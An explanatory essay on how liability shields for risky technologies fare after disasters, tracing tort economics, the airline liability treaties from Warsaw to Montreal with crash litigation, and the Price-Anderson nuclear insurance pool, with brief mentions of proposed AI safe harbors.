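# How liability shields for risky technologies survive or collapse after disasters, and what follows for AI safe harbors

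## What a liability shield is and what it means for one to survive

A liability shield is a law or treaty that limits what people harmed by a technology can recover from those who make or run it. Some shields bar lawsuits outright. Others cap the payout or send the claim to a different payer, such as an insurance pool or a government fund. The best-known examples are the airline treaties that began with the Warsaw Convention of 1929, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 for American nuclear power, the US programmes that pay people injured by vaccines, and Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from most suits over what their users post. In 2025 and 2026, legislators proposed, and in some places enacted, related protection for AI developers.

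Whether a shield lasts, whether it makes accidents more likely, and whether it treats the injured fairly are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

### How a person sues, and what a shield changes

Liability shields modify tort law, the rules under which an injured person can recover money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. In the United States, most tort law is state law, and judges built much of it case by case. The Congressional Research Service primer *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists at least three purposes of tort law: compensating people for wrongful injuries, deterring harmful conduct and punishing it.

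Suppose a chemical plant leaks and a neighbour falls ill. The neighbour would usually sue for negligence, claiming that the company failed to take reasonable care. The neighbour has to prove that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury is of a kind the courts recognise (lost revenue alone often fails). Proving causation means showing that the illness would not have happened without the breach and that the link is direct enough, which typically means that the company could have foreseen the harm. A neighbour who wins collects compensatory damages, which can include money for pain and suffering, and in egregious cases also collects punitive damages.

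Under strict liability, the neighbour need only show that the company caused the harm, not that it was careless. According to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics of the subject, negligence is the dominant rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. Strict liability also applies to defective products. The buyer must show that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the seller was careless.

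A shield alters one or more of these pieces. A cap allows the claim but limits the payout, per victim or per accident. Under a per-accident cap, the sum one person receives can depend on how many others the accident hurt. An immunity bars a whole class of claims, including claims against careless defendants, though a legislature can keep an exception for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

No-fault compensation pays injured people from a fund, regardless of who was to blame. A law can combine it with a limit on lawsuits. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress limited the liability of airlines and aircraft manufacturers and created a victims' fund in the same statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation Shielding Businesses and Individuals from Tort Liability* (2020) lists that statute among more than a dozen federal shields.

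Channelling directs all claims from an accident to one party, usually the operator, and frees its suppliers from liability. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how nuclear law combines channelling with strict liability, so that victims face a single defendant and don't have to prove fault. The maker of a faulty valve then owes the victims nothing and has one less reason to make better valves. Congress tried a different arrangement for the swine flu vaccine in 1976. Injured people had to claim against the United States instead of the manufacturer, but in specified circumstances the government could then sue the manufacturer to recover what it had paid.

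Pre-emption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A federal shield normally depends on it because tort law is mostly state law. Congress can pre-empt state law expressly in a statute, or courts can find pre-emption implied. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) traces this distinction to the Supreme Court. A federal statute can replace state law completely or set a minimum that states may exceed.

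A safe harbor protects a defendant from liability if they meet stated conditions. For example, the Child Safety Lock Act of 2005 gives certain protections to gun owners who secure their weapons with a storage or safety device. Much depends on whether meeting the condition actually prevents the harm.

### Why legislatures grant shields

The most checkable reason is that insurers will not cover the risk. Insurers do best with many small losses that arrive independently of each other, and a rare, enormous loss from a new technology gives them little record to price from. At the time of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc* (1978), a challenge to the nuclear cap, the law limited liability to $560 million per accident. The most that private insurers would then provide was $140 million, a quarter of that, by the figures of the U.S. Supreme Court. A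 similar gap exists for AI: insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, as Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out. (Trout works for an AI insurance company.)

Suppliers may also threaten to leave. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), an industry body, told the US Department of Energy that without the nuclear shield, private suppliers would be "extremely reluctant" to do nuclear business with the department. Congress accepted a similar argument in 1998, when it protected suppliers of raw materials for medical implants to keep those materials available. The argument is plausible when a supplier earns little from each sale but risks paying part of a very large judgment. It is also hard to test, because the companies threatening to leave benefit from the shield, and a legislature that grants it never learns whether they would have left.

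A government may also limit liability simply because it wants an industry to develop. The drafters of the Warsaw Convention limited airline liability to foster "the growth of the fledgling commercial aviation industry", according to a 1991 Supreme Court decision quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice. The Court's own summary of the decision says it also held that the treaty's parties cared more about this growth than about full recovery for injured passengers. This reason for limiting liability should weaken as the industry matures.

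Established industries also ask for shields, often after lawsuits have started. In June 2026 a US senator introduced a bill to bar suits against makers and sellers of stone countertop slabs over other people's misuse of their products. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists the bill as referred to committee.

### The objection from economics

Economists object that a firm which does not bear the full loss from an accident will take too little care. If a firm spends *x* on care, an accident has probability *p(x)* and would cause harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) gives an example in which an accident would cost 100. Spending 3 on care cuts its probability from 15% to 10%, and spending 6 cuts it to 8%. The totals are 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with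 high care, so moderate care is best even though high care would prevent more accidents.

A strictly liable firm that can pay in full bears the same total cost as society, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society. A firm that can lose at most *y*, an amount smaller than the harm, minimises *x + p(x)y* instead and spends less on care. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions in damage. The utility may invest too little in safety, and it may build a plant that should not be built at all. A statutory cap on liability has the same effect on a firm that could pay more than the cap.

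Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. A precaution costing $4 million a year would halve that chance.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Firm's expected liability, no cap | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Firm's expected liability, $1 billion cap | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |

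The precaution is worth buying because it costs $4 million and saves society $5 million. Without a cap, a firm able to pay would buy it. Under the $1 billion cap, the firm would spend $4 million to save itself $500,000, so it skips the precaution. It would buy the precaution only if the cap exceeded $8 billion.

Those figures assume strict liability. Shavell showed that the incentive to take care is stronger under negligence, because a firm that takes reasonable care is not liable. If courts treat this precaution as reasonable care, the firm compares the precaution's $4 million cost with its entire expected liability, and any cap above $4 billion is enough to make the precaution worthwhile. With a $1 billion cap, the firm still skips it.

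Defenders of caps can fairly reply that bankruptcy already caps liability. In the example, a firm worth $1 billion behaves the same with or without a $1 billion cap. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, therefore proposes a cap well above what the firm could pay by itself, with compulsory insurance up to the cap. If the cap in the example were $3 billion and the insurer charged a fair premium, the precaution would cut the premium from $3 million to $1.5 million. That saving is three times what the firm saved before, but still less than the precaution costs. The arrangement also depends on the insurer knowing how careful the firm is, and it is easier to verify that a plant has installed a safety device than to judge how well it trains its operators. In Shavell's model, if the insurer cannot observe care, compulsory full cover removes the firm's remaining reason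 to be careful.

The arithmetic leaves out some reasons a firm has to prevent accidents. An accident may destroy the firm's own plant or its reputation. Customers who can see a risk will pay less for a dangerous product, so firms have some reason to protect customers even without liability. People who live downwind don't have this leverage. But the prospect of a government rescue further reduces the firm's worst-case loss, a distortion Trout calls "charity hazard".

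### What safety regulation can and cannot replace

A regulator could make the precaution a condition of the firm's licence. The firm would then spend the $4 million whatever its liability, so the cap would not affect that decision. But the regulator would have to know that the precaution exists, what it costs and how well it works.

According to *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983), the choice between liability and regulation depends on four considerations: whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. A cap reduces what the firm would pay and an immunity makes suits less likely, so both strengthen the case for regulation, but neither gives the regulator more knowledge. A shield therefore reduces safety less where the important precautions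 are public and easy to inspect than where only the firm understands its hazards. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984) finds that it is generally best to use both, because regulators lack information and firms may escape suit or be unable to pay.

Even under a perfect safety rule, a firm does not pay for the harm that remains after it complies. Suppose the plant in the example earns $3 million a year after paying for the precaution but still imposes $5 million a year of expected harm on other people. Under the $1 billion cap, it bears only $500,000 of that harm, so it stays open, at a net cost to society of $2 million a year.

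### What counts as survival

After a disaster or a run of injuries, a shield can meet one of six outcomes.

- Kept intact: the legislature leaves the terms alone and courts go on applying them.
- Amended: the legislature keeps the shield but changes its terms, for instance by raising the cap or adding an exception.
- Waived by the industry: companies agree not to invoke their protection, while the law stays on the books.
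- Bypassed by courts: judges let claims through by reading the shield narrowly or its exceptions broadly.
- Replaced: a new law or treaty takes over with a different design.
- Repealed: the protection ends and ordinary tort law returns.

One shield can go through several of these outcomes over its life. Some statutes have a sunset, a date on which they lapse unless the legislature renews them, and a lapse counts as repeal here. A shield that is "kept intact" can still change in practice. With inflation at 3% a year, a cap fixed in dollars loses half its value in about 24 years, even if the legislature never amends it.

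The kind of harm matters too. A plane crash or a reactor accident happens on a known day, and the public can immediately see that people have been hurt and ask who will pay. Other harm accumulates case by case, with no single date. Workers who cut stone slabs have fallen ill and died from silica dust, the harm behind the House version of the countertop bill. *Industries line up in Washington seeking immunity through preemption of state laws*, an Advocate Magazine article opposing the bill, describes this harm. Victims may not know that a substance is harming them, as Shavell notes of invisible carcinogens, and the pattern may become a public issue only when trials or campaigns bring the cases together. An immunity can block the trials, which removes one way for people to learn that the shield is hurting them. Some disasters belong to both types. A reactor accident is sudden, but its damage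 can go on for decades, which is why *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* treats it as a "slow-burn" catastrophe.

A shield may survive because it works, because no large accident has tested it, or because the companies it protects are organised and its future victims do not yet know who they are. Its survival is therefore not evidence of merit. An article on 73 years of the airline limits, hosted by the law firm Rapoport Law (2023), argues that the reasons for them "steadily eroded" while the limits stayed in force. According to the article, claimants did sometimes defeat the limits, but usually only after long delays and costly litigation.

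## A fixed limit per victim: the airline treaties from Warsaw to Montreal

The airline limits lasted about seventy years, although the United States objected to them for most of that time. Governments amended the limits, lawyers found ways around them, airlines eventually waived them, and a new treaty replaced them in 2003.

### The bargain of 1929

The Warsaw Convention was a trade between airlines and passengers. When an accident on an international flight kills or injures a passenger, courts presume that the airline was at fault, so the passenger or family does not have to show what it did wrong. The airline is liable unless it proves that it took "all necessary measures" to avoid the harm. In return, the treaty limits the airline's liability to 125,000 gold francs per passenger, or about $8,300.

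The presumption was valuable because a crash tends to destroy the evidence and kill the witnesses, and the airline holds most of the evidence that remains. In exchange, the airline paid no more than $8,300 for each victim, however careless it had been, unless the family proved "wilful misconduct". In 1999, a US appeals court interpreted this to mean that the airline must have known its conduct would probably cause damage.

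Harakas's *Air Carrier Liability for Passenger Injury or Death Occurring During International Carriage* sets out the treaty's other terms. Families had two years to sue. They could sue only where the airline was domiciled, had its main place of business, or had sold the ticket through its own office, or at the flight's destination. They could not always sue in the passenger's home country.

The drafters set the limit to attract capital that "the fear of a single catastrophic accident" might otherwise scare away, according to a US Supreme Court account quoted in *A 73-Year Odyssey* (Rapoport and Ephraimson-Abt, 2002). The limit had an early test in 1937, when the airship Hindenburg burned while landing in New Jersey. The treaty limited passengers' claims to $8,300 each, but the airship business still collapsed.

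### How the limit lost its value

The drafters gave the limit some protection against inflation by defining the franc as a weight of gold. The limit equaled a little over 7 kilograms of gold. When the United States raised the official gold price from $20.67 to $35 an ounce in 1934, the year it joined the treaty, the limit rose from about $4,900 to about $8,300. But the government then held the price at $35 for decades before abandoning the gold standard. Moore explains in *The New Montreal Liability Convention, Major Changes in International Air Law* that this froze the limit at the last official exchange rate. At the 1995 market price, the same weight of gold was worth about $90,000.

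The table uses US consumer prices and US economic output per person to show how far the limit fell behind.

| Year | Value of $8,300 in 1934 dollars | Limit needed to keep up with prices | Limit needed to keep up with incomes | New limit agreed that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | $8,300 | $8,300 | $8,300 | – |
| 1955 | $4,150 | $16,600 | $40,000 | $16,600 |
| 1966 | $3,400 | $20,000 | $65,000 | $75,000 |
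| 1995 | $730 | $94,000 | $450,000 | none: airlines agreed to waive it |

How much value the limit seems to have lost by the 1950s depends heavily on the starting year. Measuring from 1934 makes the loss look larger, because the Depression had lowered prices and incomes and the change in the gold price had just raised the limit in dollars. From 1929 to 1955 the limit rose from $4,900 to $8,300, which kept up with prices but not with incomes. So American objections in the 1950s and 1960s had less to do with inflation than with rising incomes and the gap between the treaty and ordinary American tort law, which had no comparable limit. By 1995 the starting year hardly matters, because $8,300 was then less than four months of US output per person.

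### The Hague Protocol and the American ultimatum

Governments first raised the limit at The Hague in 1955, doubling it to 250,000 francs, or $16,600. Rapoport and Ephraimson-Abt attribute the increase to larger aircraft, the growth of mass air travel and changed economic conditions after the war; no particular crash prompted it. The doubling restored the limit's 1934 purchasing power almost exactly but did not account for the growth in incomes. The protocol took effect eight years later, once thirty countries had ratified it. The United States thought the new limit was still too low and did not ratify until 2003.

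Years of dissatisfaction, rather than a disaster, also led the US government to give six months' notice on November 15, 1965, that it would leave the Warsaw Convention. It offered to stay if other countries moved towards a limit of about $100,000 or no limit, and if the main airlines accepted $75,000 in the meantime. The airlines signed an agreement on May 13, 1966, two days before the deadline, and the government withdrew its notice.

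The 1966 Montreal Agreement was a contract among airlines, not a treaty, and covered journeys to, from or through the United States. The airlines gave up the "all necessary measures" defence and accepted strict liability up to a fixed limit per passenger. That limit was $75,000 including legal costs or $58,000 without them, according to *The Warsaw System on air carriers liability*, a history by ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation. The agreement was voluntary mostly in form. Harakas notes that the United States required foreign airlines to adhere to it as a condition of their operating permits.

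Moore's argument that the 1966 agreement was probably illegal looks weak. It relies on a clause of the Warsaw Convention that voids contracts made before an accident if they choose a different law or change which courts can hear a case, and the agreement did neither. Another article expressly allows an airline and a passenger to agree on a higher limit.

The agreement kept the United States in the system but made the system less uniform. Passengers on the same plane could face limits of $8,300, $16,600 or $75,000, depending on their tickets and on which treaties their countries had ratified. The $75,000 limit had seemed high in 1966, but by 1995 inflation had reduced its value to about $16,000 in 1966 dollars.

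### The protocols of 1971 and 1975

At Guatemala City in 1971, governments tried to replace this patchwork by agreeing to raise the limit to about $100,000 and make airlines pay up to that sum without proof of fault. In exchange, families could get no more than that from the airline, even if they proved wilful misconduct. Families would be paid faster and spend less on lawyers, while airlines and their insurers would know the most that a crash could cost them.

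Winning support for an unbreakable limit was hard in a country that already thought the limits too low, so the protocol let each country set up a supplemental plan to pay its own citizens more. Harakas points out that the fund Congress created for victims of the September 11 attacks later worked in a similar way. A second attempt, at Montreal in 1975, kept this design but removed the dependence on gold by stating the limit as 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs), an accounting unit that the International Monetary Fund bases on several major currencies.

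Neither attempt to raise the limit took effect. The 1971 protocol required thirty ratifications, including five countries that together carried 40% of the world's air traffic, which effectively gave the United States a veto. Only seven countries ratified it. The United States also rejected the 1975 version because of disagreement over how to run and fund the supplemental plan. A cargo protocol that had little to do with the dispute waited more than two decades in the US Senate because it was linked to the passenger limits.

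### Two crashes and the wilful misconduct exception

With treaty reform stalled, families turned to the courts. Moore writes in *Domicile and the Death of the Warsaw System* that virtually all US litigation over international air accidents after 1966 tried to get around the limits. One common argument was that the print on the ticket was too small. The 1966 agreement required airlines to print a warning about the limit in ten-point type, and many American courts held that an airline using smaller type lost its protection.

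The families of passengers on Korean Air Lines Flight 007 tried this argument first. A Soviet fighter shot the plane down on September 1, 1983, after it strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Within about two months, families had filed 42 lawsuits in eight federal courts. To avoid a long trial over wilful misconduct, their lawyers argued that the liability limit did not apply because the type on some of the tickets was too small. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1989 because the agreement set no penalty for small type.

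The remaining way around the $75,000 limit was to prove wilful misconduct. Later in 1989 a jury found that the airline's misconduct had caused the crash and awarded $50 million in punitive damages. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the finding, struck out the punitive damages and sent 137 passengers' cases to trial without the limit. After Russia released the flight recorders, the airline asked for a new trial. The request failed but caused more delay. According to Rapoport and Ephraimson-Abt, trials over what each family should receive did not begin until the mid-1990s, and the litigation took seventeen years in all.

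Even these families, who had defeated the treaty limit, faced a second shield. The US Death on the High Seas Act did not let them recover damages for the loss of a relative's care and companionship. They led a campaign to change the statute, but Congress changed it only for crashes from TWA Flight 800 in 1996 onwards.

The second major test came after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988. A jury found that lapses in Pan Am's security amounted to wilful misconduct, and an appeals court upheld the verdict. Moore considers this a great expansion of the exception, because terrorists, not the airline, had planted the bomb. Families could therefore recover their full losses, but not punitive damages, which the same court had already ruled out.

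Despite these victories, plaintiffs could not rely on the exception. After an American Airlines jet flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a trial judge found wilful misconduct without a trial. In 1999, three and a half years after the crash, an appeals court reversed the decision because the judge had asked whether a reasonable crew would have recognised the danger, not whether this crew actually had. It sent that second question to a jury.

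An exception of this kind makes a shield all-or-nothing. In a Warsaw case governed by the 1966 agreement, a family got either at most $75,000 or its full loss, depending on what a court decided about the crew's state of mind, so both sides had a reason to litigate for years. In 1985 Italy's Constitutional Court held that the limits violated the Italian constitution, but American courts consistently upheld them.

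### The airlines waive their own limit

Governments did not change the treaty in response to Flight 007 or Lockerbie, and the airlines acted first. In 1992 Japan's airlines waived the limits for death and injury, although no recent disaster of their own had forced them to. In 1995 the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, called a conference in Washington, and that October its members endorsed a general waiver in Kuala Lumpur. In 1996 a second agreement set out how to implement the waiver, and the arrangement took effect in 1997.

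Under the IATA agreements, airlines accepted strict liability for up to 100,000 SDRs per passenger. Above that sum, they kept the "all necessary measures" defence, but their liability had no limit. Families could therefore recover their full loss without proving wilful misconduct, unless the airline proved its defence. About 122 airlines signed the first agreement, and Rapoport and Ephraimson-Abt put the signatories' share of the industry at more than 90%.

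Industries rarely give up a shield that their lawyers have defended for decades. Moore credits the Lockerbie rulings for the airlines' waiver, while Harakas emphasises Japan's example and the deadlock among governments. These explanations are compatible. The court cases had shown that, after years of legal fees and bad publicity, the limit might still fail in the crashes where it mattered most, and the deadlock made a better treaty unlikely. The crashes probably contributed by making the limit less valuable to the airlines. They did not produce a quick political response, since the waiver came twelve years after Flight 007 and seven years after Lockerbie.

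The waiver made a large difference to families. When a Birgenair charter flight crashed off the Dominican Republic in 1996, the older Warsaw and Hague rules limited families to about $16,000 per victim. After the Air France Concorde crash near Paris in 2000, families received about $1.6 million per victim on average, most of them within a year. This comparison comes from Rapoport and Ephraimson-Abt, who write from the victims' side. The waiver does not explain all of the hundredfold gap, because the Concorde families also had possible claims against the aircraft's manufacturer, a tyre manufacturer and an American airline, all of which had their own reasons to settle quickly.

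A crash at Little Rock, Arkansas, in June 1999 better shows the gain in speed. The airline dropped its remaining defence under pressure from the judge, who scheduled the first damages trial for June 2000. Most of the international passengers' claims had settled by the end of that year. But the waiver also cost the airline a chance to share the bill with the US government, which it sought because of alleged mistakes by air traffic controllers. The judge refused because the airline owed international passengers money under its promise to pay, not because it had been negligent.

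The waiver was also weak as a contract, because an airline could leave the agreement at fairly short notice and return to the old limits.

### The Montreal Convention

In May 1999 governments wrote most of the airlines' arrangement into a new treaty, the Montreal Convention. It took effect on November 4, 2003, sixty days after the thirtieth ratification. By October 2024 it had 140 member states, according to ICAO.

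The Montreal Convention has two tiers of liability. The airline is strictly liable for proven losses up to a threshold, originally 100,000 SDRs per passenger. For losses above the threshold, the law presumes that the airline was negligent, and the airline must pay in full unless it proves either that the harm did not result from any negligence or wrongful act by the airline or its staff, or that it resulted solely from the negligence or wrongful act of someone else. An airline that was 1% to blame must still pay the family in full, though the treaty leaves it free to seek money from others who were at fault.

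The treaty still protects airlines in some ways. It bars punitive damages, and a passenger's own negligence can reduce the award. The airline is liable for a passenger's death or bodily injury only if an "accident" caused it, which the Supreme Court has defined as an unexpected or unusual event external to the passenger. Under the same wording in the Warsaw Convention, the Court held in 1991 that passengers could not recover for mental injury alone. The treaty also keeps true caps for lesser harms, which since December 2024 have been about $8,400 for a passenger's delay and about $2,000 for lost baggage.

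Families can also sue in the passenger's home country if the airline operates there and certain other conditions are met. Moore objects that this destroys uniformity, one of the Warsaw Convention's main aims, because victims of the same crash may now receive very different sums under their own countries' laws. That is true, but the old system had not treated victims uniformly since at least 1966, and where it did, it often paid them all too little.

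The Montreal Convention requires a review every five years to prevent a repeat of the slow decay after 1934. If inflation since the last revision exceeds 10%, the threshold rises, and the change takes effect six months after ICAO notifies the member states, unless a majority of them object. No conference or new ratification is necessary. In the 2014 review inflation was 8.2%, so the threshold did not change, but the next review counted that inflation too.

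| In force from | Threshold in SDRs | Approximate value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| November 4, 2003 | 100,000 | $132,000 (at the 2002 rate) |
| December 30, 2009 | 113,100 | $179,000 |
| December 28, 2019 | 128,821 | $178,000 |
| December 28, 2024 | 151,880 | $202,500 |

The last row, from ICAO's *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999*, is the threshold now in force. Indexing has worked as designed, but the threshold has not kept up with US prices. The SDR was worth $1.58 when the US Department of Transportation's *Inflation Adjustments to Liability Limits Governed by the Montreal Convention* (2009) announced the first increase, and only $1.33 in October 2024. Over that period the threshold rose by 34% in SDRs but only 13% in dollars, while US consumer prices rose by more than 40%. This would be a serious loss for American families if the threshold were a cap.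 But the threshold only marks the point where the airline gains a defence, so the loss matters mainly when the airline can show that it was not negligent.

### One death claim under each treaty

Suppose a passenger dies in a crash and the family can prove $1.5 million in losses. The table shows the most the airline would owe, excluding legal costs, using the current Montreal threshold.

| What the court concludes | Warsaw Convention, 1929 | Warsaw with the 1966 agreement | Montreal Convention |
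|---|---|---|---|
| The airline has proved that it was not at fault | $0 | $75,000 | $202,500 |
| The airline was negligent, or nobody can tell | $8,300 | $75,000 | $1.5 million |
| The family has proved wilful misconduct | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

The treaties differ most in the middle row, which probably covers most crashes. Families had to prove the worst kind of conduct to recover their full losses under the Warsaw Convention, but they recover them by default under the Montreal Convention. A family with smaller losses gains less from the change. The threshold is not a guaranteed payment, so someone who can prove losses of only $150,000 receives $150,000.

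If a negligent crash kills 200 passengers with losses like these, the airline's total liability is capped at $1.66 million under the original Warsaw limit, compared with $300 million under the Montreal Convention. If the economic argument against caps is right, the old treaty weakened airlines' incentive to take care. The treaty's history cannot show whether it caused crashes, because airlines had other reasons to be careful, governments regulated their safety, and flying became much safer during the decades when the limits were in force.

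Because the Warsaw limit applied per victim and not per accident, it at least did not shrink as the death toll rose.

### How the new treaty has fared after crashes

The disappearance of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370 in March 2014, with 239 people on board, was an extreme test of the presumption of fault. Searchers have never found the main wreckage, and nobody knows what happened. Under the Warsaw Convention, families would have had to prove wilful misconduct to recover more than the fixed limit, with no flight recorders or witnesses to help them.

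On December 5, 2025, a Beijing court ordered payment of more than 2.9 million yuan (about $410,000) in each of eight MH370 cases. Bernama's *Beijing Court Rules in MH370 Compensation Cases* (2025) reports that the court applied the Montreal Convention together with Chinese law, and that the award covers funeral costs, emotional distress and other losses. The sum is more than twice the threshold that applied in 2014, so the court evidently awarded damages beyond the strict-liability tier. This is consistent with the treaty's design, because an airline that cannot explain a disappearance will struggle to prove that it was not negligent.

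Even under the treaty, the judgment came almost twelve years after the flight. By then 47 other families had settled and withdrawn their suits, and 23 cases were still pending, according to Euronews' *Chinese court orders Malaysian Airlines to pay damages to families* (2025).

The dispute after the crash of Germanwings Flight 9525 was over the amount of compensation. In March 2015 the co-pilot deliberately flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The airline had little prospect of a defence under the Montreal Convention, because it was liable for the wrongful acts of its own staff. Its parent company, Lufthansa, paid compensation, but many relatives thought the sums for suffering and grief were far too low. In 2020 a court in Essen rejected their claim for more, holding that the state, not Lufthansa, was responsible for monitoring pilots' medical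 fitness. The treaty removes the cap on damages, but national law still decides which losses count and how much to award for them.

Air India Flight 171 crashed seconds after leaving Ahmedabad for London on June 12, 2025, killing 260 people, some of them on the ground. The treaty does not cover claims for those on the ground, because they were not passengers. A year later, the airline had made interim payments of 2.5 million rupees (about £21,000) each, roughly a seventh of the Montreal threshold, to the families of 96% of the dead, according to Massachusetts Sun's *Air India completes interim compensation of Rs 25 lakh each*. The airline's parent group had also arranged charitable payments of 10 million rupees each, and 91% of the families had received them.

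The airline then began offering final settlements. The daughter of a former chief minister of Gujarat who died in the crash accused Air India of pressing families to give up their legal rights. In IANS's *Air India denies putting pressure on families of AI-171 Boeing crash victims* (2026), the airline replied that there was no deadline and that families could wait for the official findings. It also said that the settlement document protected the airline from further claims but did not shield manufacturers.

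Those findings could affect how much the airline pays. If the investigators blame the crew, the airline will find it very hard to avoid paying in full, because it is responsible for its employees. If they blame only a defect in the aircraft, the airline could argue that a third party was solely at fault and limit its payment to the threshold. Families would then have to recover the rest from the manufacturer. On November 18, 2026, the Indian government told the country's Supreme Court that the final report needed another two to three weeks (James, 2026, *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told*). A family that settles before the report appears gets its money sooner but gives up its claim against the airline without knowing how strong it was.

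### Claims against manufacturers

The Warsaw and Montreal Conventions cover airlines, not the companies that build aircraft and their parts. Unlike nuclear law, which channels all claims to the plant's operator, aviation law leaves manufacturers open to ordinary lawsuits, even over crashes for which the airline is also liable. In September 2025, families of four Air India passengers sued Boeing and the parts maker Honeywell in Delaware, blaming faulty fuel switches. According to KSL's *Boeing, Honeywell sued by Air India crash victim families*, statements by US and Indian officials had pointed to the pilots.

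Unlike a family suing an airline, a family suing a manufacturer usually has to prove that the product was defective, with no presumption in its favour and no guaranteed first tier. But the treaty's ban on punitive damages does not protect the manufacturer. After an Alaska Airlines jet crashed off California in 2000, families pursued Boeing and McDonnell Douglas as well as the airline. A judge dismissed the punitive claims against the airline but left those against the other defendants in place.

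The treaty's rules on where to sue do not apply to manufacturers either. *Addressing Non Conformity Under the Montreal Convention* (Kwak, 2025) argues that the lack of a strict-liability regime for manufacturers encourages forum shopping, in which families seek the most favourable court, often an American one. Even in American courts, claims against manufacturers can take years. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* reported that in August 2026 Boeing was preparing to face a third federal jury over the 2019 crash of a 737 MAX in Ethiopia.

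Manufacturers sometimes help pay compensation without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault. After Swissair Flight 111 crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998, Boeing and the airline jointly agreed not to contest liability and to pay passengers' families full compensation, provided the families had no remaining claim for punitive damages.

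## An industry insurance pool with a ceiling: the Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the total that the public can recover from all the companies responsible for an American nuclear accident, whereas the Warsaw Convention set a limit for each passenger. In exchange for this limit, the Act, unlike the Convention, arranges in advance for money to pay claims. For a large reactor, about $16.3 billion is now available, most of which would come from the owners of other reactors.

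### Why Congress acted in 1957

The US government kept nuclear power to itself until 1954, when Congress opened it to private companies. The U.S. Supreme Court later recounted in *Duke Power* that industry spokesmen told Congress a major accident was extremely unlikely, but that companies would have to leave the field unless Congress limited their liability. These positions are consistent, because a tiny chance of an enormous loss adds little to average costs but can still deter a board if the loss would bankrupt the company.

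At the time, insurers would provide only about $60 million of cover. The Act required reactor owners to buy all of it, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The Act capped liability at the combined $560 million, however much damage an accident did. The Court described that figure as a "starting point", and Congress did not base it on an estimate of what an accident would cost.

### From government money to an industry pool

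At first, taxpayers would have paid for most of a large accident. In 1975 Congress shifted much of that burden to the industry by creating retrospective premiums, which reactor owners pay only after an accident. If the damage exceeded the private insurance, every owner would pay between $2 million and $5 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened.

The ceiling stayed at $560 million, so each dollar from the owners replaced a dollar from the government. In 1978 the 63 operating reactors would have contributed $315 million, insurers $140 million and the government $105 million. At those rates, the 84th reactor would have ended the government's share, and each one after that would have raised the ceiling.

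By then inflation had cut the ceiling's value by more than half. To keep up with consumer prices since 1957, the ceiling would have needed to be about $1.3 billion in 1978. In 1988 Congress raised the maximum premium to $63 million per reactor, more than twelve times the old figure, and required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, to adjust it for inflation at least every five years. Congress raised the maximum premium again in 2005, to $95.8 million.

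### How a claim moves through the layers

If a large reactor releases radiation and its neighbours lose homes, income or health, the site's insurance pays the first $500 million of compensation. American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies, is the only seller of this cover. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million in 2025.

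If claims exceed $500 million, the owners of all the reactors in the pool divide the excess equally. The pool has 95 members: 94 working reactors and a closed one in California that still takes part. Each can owe up to $158.0 million, plus a 5% surcharge if claims and legal costs exhaust the pool, which makes $165.9 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) therefore gives the ceiling as about $16.3 billion:

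$500 million + (95 × $165.9 million) ≈ $16.3 billion

Above the ceiling, victims depend on Congress. Within 90 days of a court finding that damage may exceed the ceiling, the president must send Congress an estimate of the excess and at least one plan for paying it. The U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, where the Act now appears, commits Congress to do what it finds necessary for "full and prompt compensation" and lets it tax reactor owners to fund the payments. But the Act sets aside no money for this, and a future Congress could vote for less than full payment.

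The table follows three accidents of different sizes through the layers, counting legal costs as part of the damage.

| Total damage | Site's insurance | All reactor owners together | Cost per reactor | Left to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $9.5 billion | $100 million | nothing |
| $30 billion | $500 million | $15.8 billion | $165.9 million | $13.7 billion |

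The owner of the damaged reactor pays the same premium per reactor as everyone else. In the $10 billion accident, a company whose only reactor was damaged would pay $100 million, or 1% of the damage, even if its own carelessness had caused the accident. A company with 20 reactors could owe $3.3 billion for a larger accident at another company's plant. This gives owners a financial reason to watch one another. When they set up a body to inspect each other's plants in 1979, however, the premium was at most $5 million per reactor, so fear of another accident like that year's at Three Mile Island better explains the decision.

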